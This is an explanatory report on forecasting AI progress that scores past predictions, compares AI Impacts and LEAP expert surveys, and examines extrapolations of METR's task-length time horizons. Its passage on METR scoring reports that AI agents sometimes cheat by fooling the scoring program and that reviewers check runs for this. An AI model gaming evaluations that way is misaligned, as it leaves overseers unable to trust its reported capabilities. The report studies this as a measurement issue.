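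However, no mathematician had read the whole argument. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean among mathematicians, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance before it considers a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the institute's president said in December that it had not decided what to do. Mathematicians are also working through a separate 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who did not use AI.

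The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that Alpöge does not have a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. They may be right about what mathematicians want. But a forecaster who said that no AI would settle the hypothesis before 2050 was predicting that its truth would stay unknown, and it is now known about as securely as that of any long theorem.

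The 2054 forecast is a little harder to score because the question may have required an AI to work without a mathematician's guidance. If it did, the Riemann proof doesn't clearly qualify, since Alpöge chose the approach. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result might fit better, but it hasn't been verified to the same standard. Even on this strict reading, 2054 looks decades too late.

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Independent check |
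|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, made in 2021 | 12.7% by June 2022, 52% by June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | Google's own figure, on public problems |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, made in 2021 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Two systems, July 2025 | Official graders for DeepMind, former medallists for OpenAI |
| Same, made in 2022 | AI experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | As above | As above |
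| FrontierMath at the end of 2025, AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI maintains the test |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026, made in August 2025 | Todd 32%, most of the panel lower | 94% by September 2026 | As above, with corrected problems |
| Famous unsolved problem, made in December 2024 | About 2054 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Several proof checkers, no complete human reading |
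| A further Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 10% | As above | As above |

The last forecast comes from Understanding AI, and the people who made it already knew about OpenAI's claim to have solved Navier–Stokes. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had also recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

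Todd blames two mistakes for most of his errors. The first was misjudging the rate of progress. AI systems had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast a number halfway between the two. Progress stayed at the faster rate, and he had also given too little weight to the chance that it would speed up again.

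Suppose that scores on some test rose by 8 points a year until 2024 and have risen by 15 points a year since. A gap of 30 points takes two years to close at the newer rate and almost four at the older one. Averaging the two rates gives 11.5 points a year and an answer of 2.6 years. With only a year of faster progress as evidence, that was a sensible central estimate. The error was more in treating 2.6 years as a likely outcome, when the evidence supported either two years or almost four.

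Todd's second mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% two years after the start, while one who doubles the score every six months will expect 32%.

A score can't keep doubling all the way to 100%, so forecasters often work with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which can keep doubling while the score levels off near the top. On FrontierMath, the score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds doubled about every 2.4 months. Nine more months at that rate gives a score of about 90%, whereas adding points at the 2025 pace gives about 70%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. However, this calculation was made after the result was known, the test's problems changed along the way,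 and many other tests have not followed any smooth curve. Still, Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

Neither mistake fully explains his 7% forecast for a Millennium problem. He had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many mathematicians shared that view. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is still unclear whether Claude's proof contains either. Rubinstein's analysis finds an unexpected link between prime numbers and elliptic curves, but specialists have had only weeks to study it.

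Forecasters should not respond by making every date earlier, because some forecasts were too optimistic. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 88%. The score was 55% to 72% when people answered, and the best system reached 80.9%. Progress on a scale is easier than it looks near the bottom and harder near the top.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

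In mathematics, unlike in most work, a program can check whether a proof is correct. Reinforcement learning depends on telling successful attempts from failures, so a reliable check that takes little compute lets a model learn from a practically unlimited number of attempts. The check also helps after training, when the model searches for an answer.

Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and a mathematician can rely on Lean to pick out the proofs that work. Now suppose the same model has the same chance of success at a task with no automatic check, such as writing a plan for a new hospital, and a judge recognises every good plan but also approves 1% of the bad ones. Out of 5,000 plans, the judge will approve about five good ones and fifty bad ones, so an approved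 plan chosen at random has only a 9% chance of being good.

The same contrast appears within mathematics. Volunteers verified the Riemann proof in a day, and Claude shortened it by more than 99% within a week, because Lean could confirm after each change that the proof still held. Explaining the proof has gone more slowly, and no program can check whether a reader has understood it. Rubinstein's account of the proof's ideas, written with help from three companies' AI systems, was still incomplete at 265 pages.

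Prose is a similar case. The late November issue of thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported the shortened proof and also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has repeatedly tried to get good fiction from them and finds it very hard, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who considers one of the newest models great at writing. They have no agreed score to settle this, and a developer who wants to train a model to write better novels lacks one too.

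This doesn't prove that progress will stay confined to mathematics and code. An imperfect check can still be good enough to train on. People are also paying for AI to do much more than prove theorems. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. However, Todd and most other forecasters have so far been right in predicting that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

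Some people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* recounts a 2024 conversation in which Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but also describes another, in which AI systems solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

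How far the proof should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the proof was if AGI is near than if it is not. Someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 30% chance should move to 56% if they think the proof was three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then, but only to 34% if they think it was 1.2 times as likely. The evidence favours the lower end. The case for a high ratio rested on the belief that only a broadly capable mind could prove such a theorem, but a system that had learned largely from problems with checkable answers helped to prove it without being broadly capable in that sense.

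## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked researchers about human-level AI and received 63 answers. AI Impacts ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing panel since June 2025. Both organizations approach people directly, so their results should be less skewed than a collection of public predictions. The answers still depend heavily on how the question is worded.

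### From 2,778 answers to one date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. The team collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In 2022 they had written to a random half of the authors at two of these venues and received 738 replies, or 17%. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. In 2023 respondents could claim $50, because a trial had shown that payment brought in more replies.

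The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

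Half of the respondents, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The others gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve, and the researchers turned these into a single date:

1. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. This is a flexible curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%.
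2. They averaged the curves, year by year.
3. They reported the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years respectively, and that each person's curve is 1 − 2^(−t/m), the simplest gamma curve, where t is the number of years from now and m is that person's 50% point. At 18 years the curves give probabilities of 92%, 46% and 12%, which average 50%, so the survey would report 18 years. Averaging the three dates would give 42 years. Averaging the curves limits how far one extreme answer can move the result. In 2023 the researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years, which would dominate an average of dates but only adds a curve that stays at zero to an average of curves.

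The averaged curve reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. In 2023 it put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 at 10%. The average would be the same if every respondent gave 10%, or if a tenth were certain and the rest had ruled it out. Individual answers varied widely, so a minority with short timelines probably accounted for much of that early probability.

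### How the date has moved

The averaged curve reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey and in 2060 in the 2022 survey. The two are easy to compare because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the earlier questions and went to authors at the same two conferences. The one-year difference is not meaningful, since AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059 and changed it after cleaning the data differently. The date then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the December 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to about 18 in a little over eight years, whereas it would have stayed the same if respondents always put AGI the same distance away.

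The larger pool of respondents in 2023 explains little of the change that year, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Researchers were more probably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released between the two surveys. Their views on particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

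The task forecasts are hard to score because AI Impacts keeps tasks in the survey even if AI can arguably do them already, and a gamma curve cannot place any probability in the past. A task that some respondents considered finished would therefore still get a future date. The order in which respondents expected achievements is easier to judge. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems. AI systems have since proved such theorems, while people still argue about whether they can write good fiction.

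AI Impacts published the 2042 figure almost two years after surveying the researchers. They responded before the Olympiad medals of 2025 and later developments, so the figure can't show how researchers have reacted to them.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The form of the question changes the date a great deal. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040), while people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34 (2057). Combining all the answers gives 2047. The survey assigned the forms at random, so the two groups must have held much the same views. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, say that they do not know which form is more accurate. Perhaps people without a firm view choose modest numbers either way, which would make HLMI look distant when they give probabilities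 and close when they give years.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks has a much bigger effect. AI Impacts asked 774 respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. The two dates should almost coincide, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

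Comparing dates somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the curve for full automation is so flat. It rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. A straight line between those points would reach 15% in 2047, when the HLMI curve reaches 50%. The true curve probably bends and would be a little higher by then, but the disagreement between random samples of the same researchers would still be very large.

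Grace and her co-authors do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have been more cautious about full automation because they first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category they named was computing and mathematics, which looks like a poor choice after the results of 2026. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would actually replace people.

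The last of these misreadings is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues write that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". At one point they also describe HLMI as doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar taken from an older survey by other researchers. Both errors make the gap between the HLMI and full automation estimates seem easier to explain than it is.

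Another result from 2023 is closer to the earlier date, 2047. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest will take another twenty at the same speed. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But respondents had typically worked in their area for only five years, and a job may need skills that belong to no research area. The calculation is therefore only a weak reason to take the HLMI date more seriously than 2116. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should also mention that they gave 2116 when AI Impacts asked about jobs.

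### Whether current methods are enough

Researchers also disagree about how AGI might come about. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is compatible with a median of 2042, which leaves seventeen years to invent new methods. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since one respondent might count heavy use of reinforcement learning as current and another as new. If AGI arrives, people will probably disagree about whether the 76% were right. Their answer matters more for the assumed rate of progress, because a forecaster who derives a date for AGI directly from growth in computing power is assuming something that most of these respondents doubted.

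### LEAP and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for their standing in their fields and sends them new questions every month. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

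Surveying the same people more than once makes it possible to distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who is answering, which is difficult on Metaculus. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Both groups came to expect somewhat more from AI, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

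The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey behind the panel's AGI forecast, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI in the survey means a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

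| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Below that of people | Below that of people | Up to five times that of people |
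| On sale? | Not required | Not required | Required |
| 50% date | 2047 (2023 survey), 2042 (2024 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP members estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

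Without the condition, the dates are later. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 0.80 × 50% = 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, about seven years later than a headline date of 2050. This is only an estimate, since it combines medians from separate answers.

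LEAP's bar is lower than that for HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work, accepts a much higher cost and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents had given in 2023 and 2024, even after another year or more of rapid progress. LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel agree might add a few years, and the two organisations also combine answers differently. Most likely, LEAP's members are more cautious about AI, in which case forecasts depend on who is asked as well as on the question.

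A footnote in the institute's own summary somewhat confusingly describes AGI as the first commercial system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best performer but drops the requirement to cover every occupation. The longer definition is the one to use when comparing forecasts.

### Forecasting the other panelists

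In 2025 the institute gave the LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP members would choose each description in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the figure was the average prediction of the share of members who would choose that description.

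A reader pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that a share of votes is not a probability. A poll analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share is then 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%. But the most likely share is 10%, and a panelist who misread the question as asking for a probability would write 20%. The same beliefs can produce three answers, and nobody knows which of these the respondents had in mind.

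The institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. Its researchers defended the format, arguing that they can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That helps a project meant to find out who forecasts well. But the institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability, and the 23% figure is of little use as evidence of what experts believe.

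The AGI question is better in this respect because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of that majority. But their answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks experts will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050.

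### An early check on the panel

Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040. For example, the median expert expects robotaxis to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Apart from mathematics, the best early check on their accuracy is a forecast about METR's measure of the length of software tasks an AI system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026 the best system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half.

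LEAP members predicted what METR's best figure would be at the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median had proved too low within three weeks, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new figure.

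The official comparison can't be made until the end of the year, and the timing of METR's publication makes the result look more surprising than it was, because Anthropic had developed the model well before then. Still, the medians look too low, which fits the general underestimation that Todd found.

The panel's longer forecast is harder to explain. A rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours in December is a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the figure would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 for 8 hours, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

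### Objections and replies

A response rate of 15% raises the worry that mostly the people who care most about AGI answered. Katja Grace's *FAQ*, a reply to critics by the leader of the AI Impacts surveys, points out that about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people and that a recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. The invitation was vague, so people had little reason to let their opinions decide whether they took part, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked up background information on people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. They expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than others did, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

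Enthusiasts can't account for much of the result either. Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average for that year only from 50% to (50 − 7.6) ÷ (100 − 7.6), or about 46%, and make the date perhaps two or three years later. Nobody can do the same calculation for the 85% who did not answer. Grace concedes that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate, and most of her detailed defence concerns answers about human extinction, not dates.

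She also rejects the suggestion that AI Impacts might favour results that please its funders, which include organisations concerned about AI risk. Much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias, and she says funding for such work has been easy to find. AI Impacts also published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can check the analysis.

LEAP chose its members by judgement, which is less transparent than writing to every author at a conference. But the choice of professions seems to have made little difference. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The experts disagreed much more within these groups than between them. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50%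 of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

Grace and her colleagues accept that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that their answers are inconsistent. The predictions are so far apart that most must be wrong by a wide margin. Grace's team argues that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove an error that a question's wording causes in everyone who reads it. The gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that such errors are large.

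Adding trained forecasters to panels has not eliminated error or disagreement. LEAP's superforecasters predicted faster growth than its experts did in the length of software tasks AI can complete, but an earlier group of superforecasters had nearly ruled out the Olympiad gold medals that AI systems went on to win. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially. Skill at predicting elections and wars a year ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event such as the arrival of AGI.

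Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved AGI forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Grace answers that governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate AI, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She describes the results as rough estimates that need closer study and warns against acting on the exact numbers. Her argument is a sensible defence of running the surveys, but it doesn't justify treating 2042 as a deadline.

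### Agreement between methods

Forecasts of AGI from expert surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier since 2020. This agreement is good evidence that AI has advanced faster than the forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence for the new dates. The methods are not fully independent, because the people behind them saw the same products appear and many read one another's forecasts. They could all have reacted too much or too little to the same news. Sarma and colleagues do regard the methods as independent and think the agreement strengthens the evidence, though they add that all the methods have serious limitations.

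Forecasters also agree more about direction than about dates. Grace and her colleagues cite a 2023 review in which forecasts based mainly on judgement had medians between 2039 and 2060, while forecasts from explicit models ranged from 2052 to after the year 3000. Different definitions explain some of that spread, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

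Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues say that influential models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. Investors who expect AGI soon will pay for more chips and researchers, which could bring it closer, while a government that believes the same forecast might restrict development and delay it. People with a stake in AI companies also have a reason to push prediction market prices towards the forecast they prefer, which is easy when a market has few traders and a distant date. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose progress they predict. Independence would remove the motive to mislead, but an honest forecast could still come true because it attracted investment.

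## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters can extrapolate this measurement instead of relying on opinions from surveys and panels about how fast AI is advancing. METR is fairly independent of the companies whose models it tests. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. The AI Futures Project, among others, bases its forecasts partly on METR's results.

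The idea came from a pattern in how AI agents fail. Agents are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge needed for any single step. If so, long tasks should be harder for them than short ones. METR found that the time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

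### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes its procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the results.

1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
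3. It connects a model to tools and has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.
5. It compares the horizons of leading models with their release dates and fits a trend.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, which can take the form

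chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that k is about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by a third.

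The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That is hard to believe, since models from early 2025 already completed METR's short tasks almost every time, so the curve is probably a poor guide at very high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The published figures are therefore of limited use to an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

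A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time on average, and its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of METR's tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

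### Values and doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons from METR's chart as it stood in April 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

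Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in fourteen months, or one doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.8 months at the low end and 2.1 months at the high end, so a forecaster can't get a reliable rate from the latest model alone.

METR originally estimated, from models going back to 2019, that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised figures of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), against threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of developers' total spending on computation and can no longer grow so much faster than that total.

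METR has also converted results from nine other benchmarks into time horizons. The benchmarks cover scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. On most of them, time horizons grew at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling, but their lengths differed greatly between benchmarks. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single time horizon for software tasks isn't enough to judge how close AI is to general capability.

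*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The summary attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, but METR's own figure for that plot was seven. Both figures are still reasonable to try in an extrapolation.

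### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time left is d × log₂(H/h), where h is the present horizon, H is the target and d is the doubling time. In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 645, which is 9.3 doublings. That would take about 37 months (until June 2029) if each doubling takes four months, or about 65 months (until October 2031) if each takes seven.

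Tripling the target to 6,000 hours has little effect on the projected date. It adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Errors in the present horizon matter equally little. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would make the date about six weeks earlier. The doubling time matters much more, because each month added to it delays the date by more than nine months.

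The doubling time may also change. If it starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take about 25 months. If each takes 10% longer, they take about 57 months. METR compared several curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling from the data, but it doesn't rule one out.

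Reaching the target would not amount to AGI either, because it covers only software tasks that a program can score. If AI's horizon in another necessary kind of work is a thousand times shorter, its horizon there would have to double ten more times, which would take another 40 months at the faster rate and almost six years at the slower one.

### Where the measurements run out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models narrowed, but Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks in the new collection, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR,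 as Lee reports. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon is a better starting point for the calculation because it falls at shorter tasks and so stays within the measurable range for longer.

Even below that limit, the estimates depend on the tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026.

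Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. A person working full time needs five weeks to attempt a 200-hour task, and METR prefers to have several successful attempts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff doubts that METR can produce enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. The essay also abandons an earlier forecast as too low, because agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. It argues that this made it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

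Those successes also show why task length alone is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A compiler takes a huge amount of work to write, but its specification is exact and the programmer can test each part. A vague task of the same length may be much harder for an agent.

Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on how METR scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing three times and fooling the scoring program three times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR leaves those runs out. The model's 50% horizon would be longer than eight hours under the first and third rules, but shorter under the second. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding on a score. Their decisions matter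 most for long tasks, because there are few other results to outweigh them.

Because direct measurement is so uncertain, some forecasters estimate horizons from other scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes the relationship still holds where METR cannot check it.

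### Objections to the tasks and the scale

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He criticises the tasks and the figures for how long they take people. METR had itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores them, so they leave little room for value judgments. They do not require an agent to coordinate or compete with others, they rarely involve a scarce resource, and mistakes in them rarely have severe consequences, such as the permanent loss of a customer's database.

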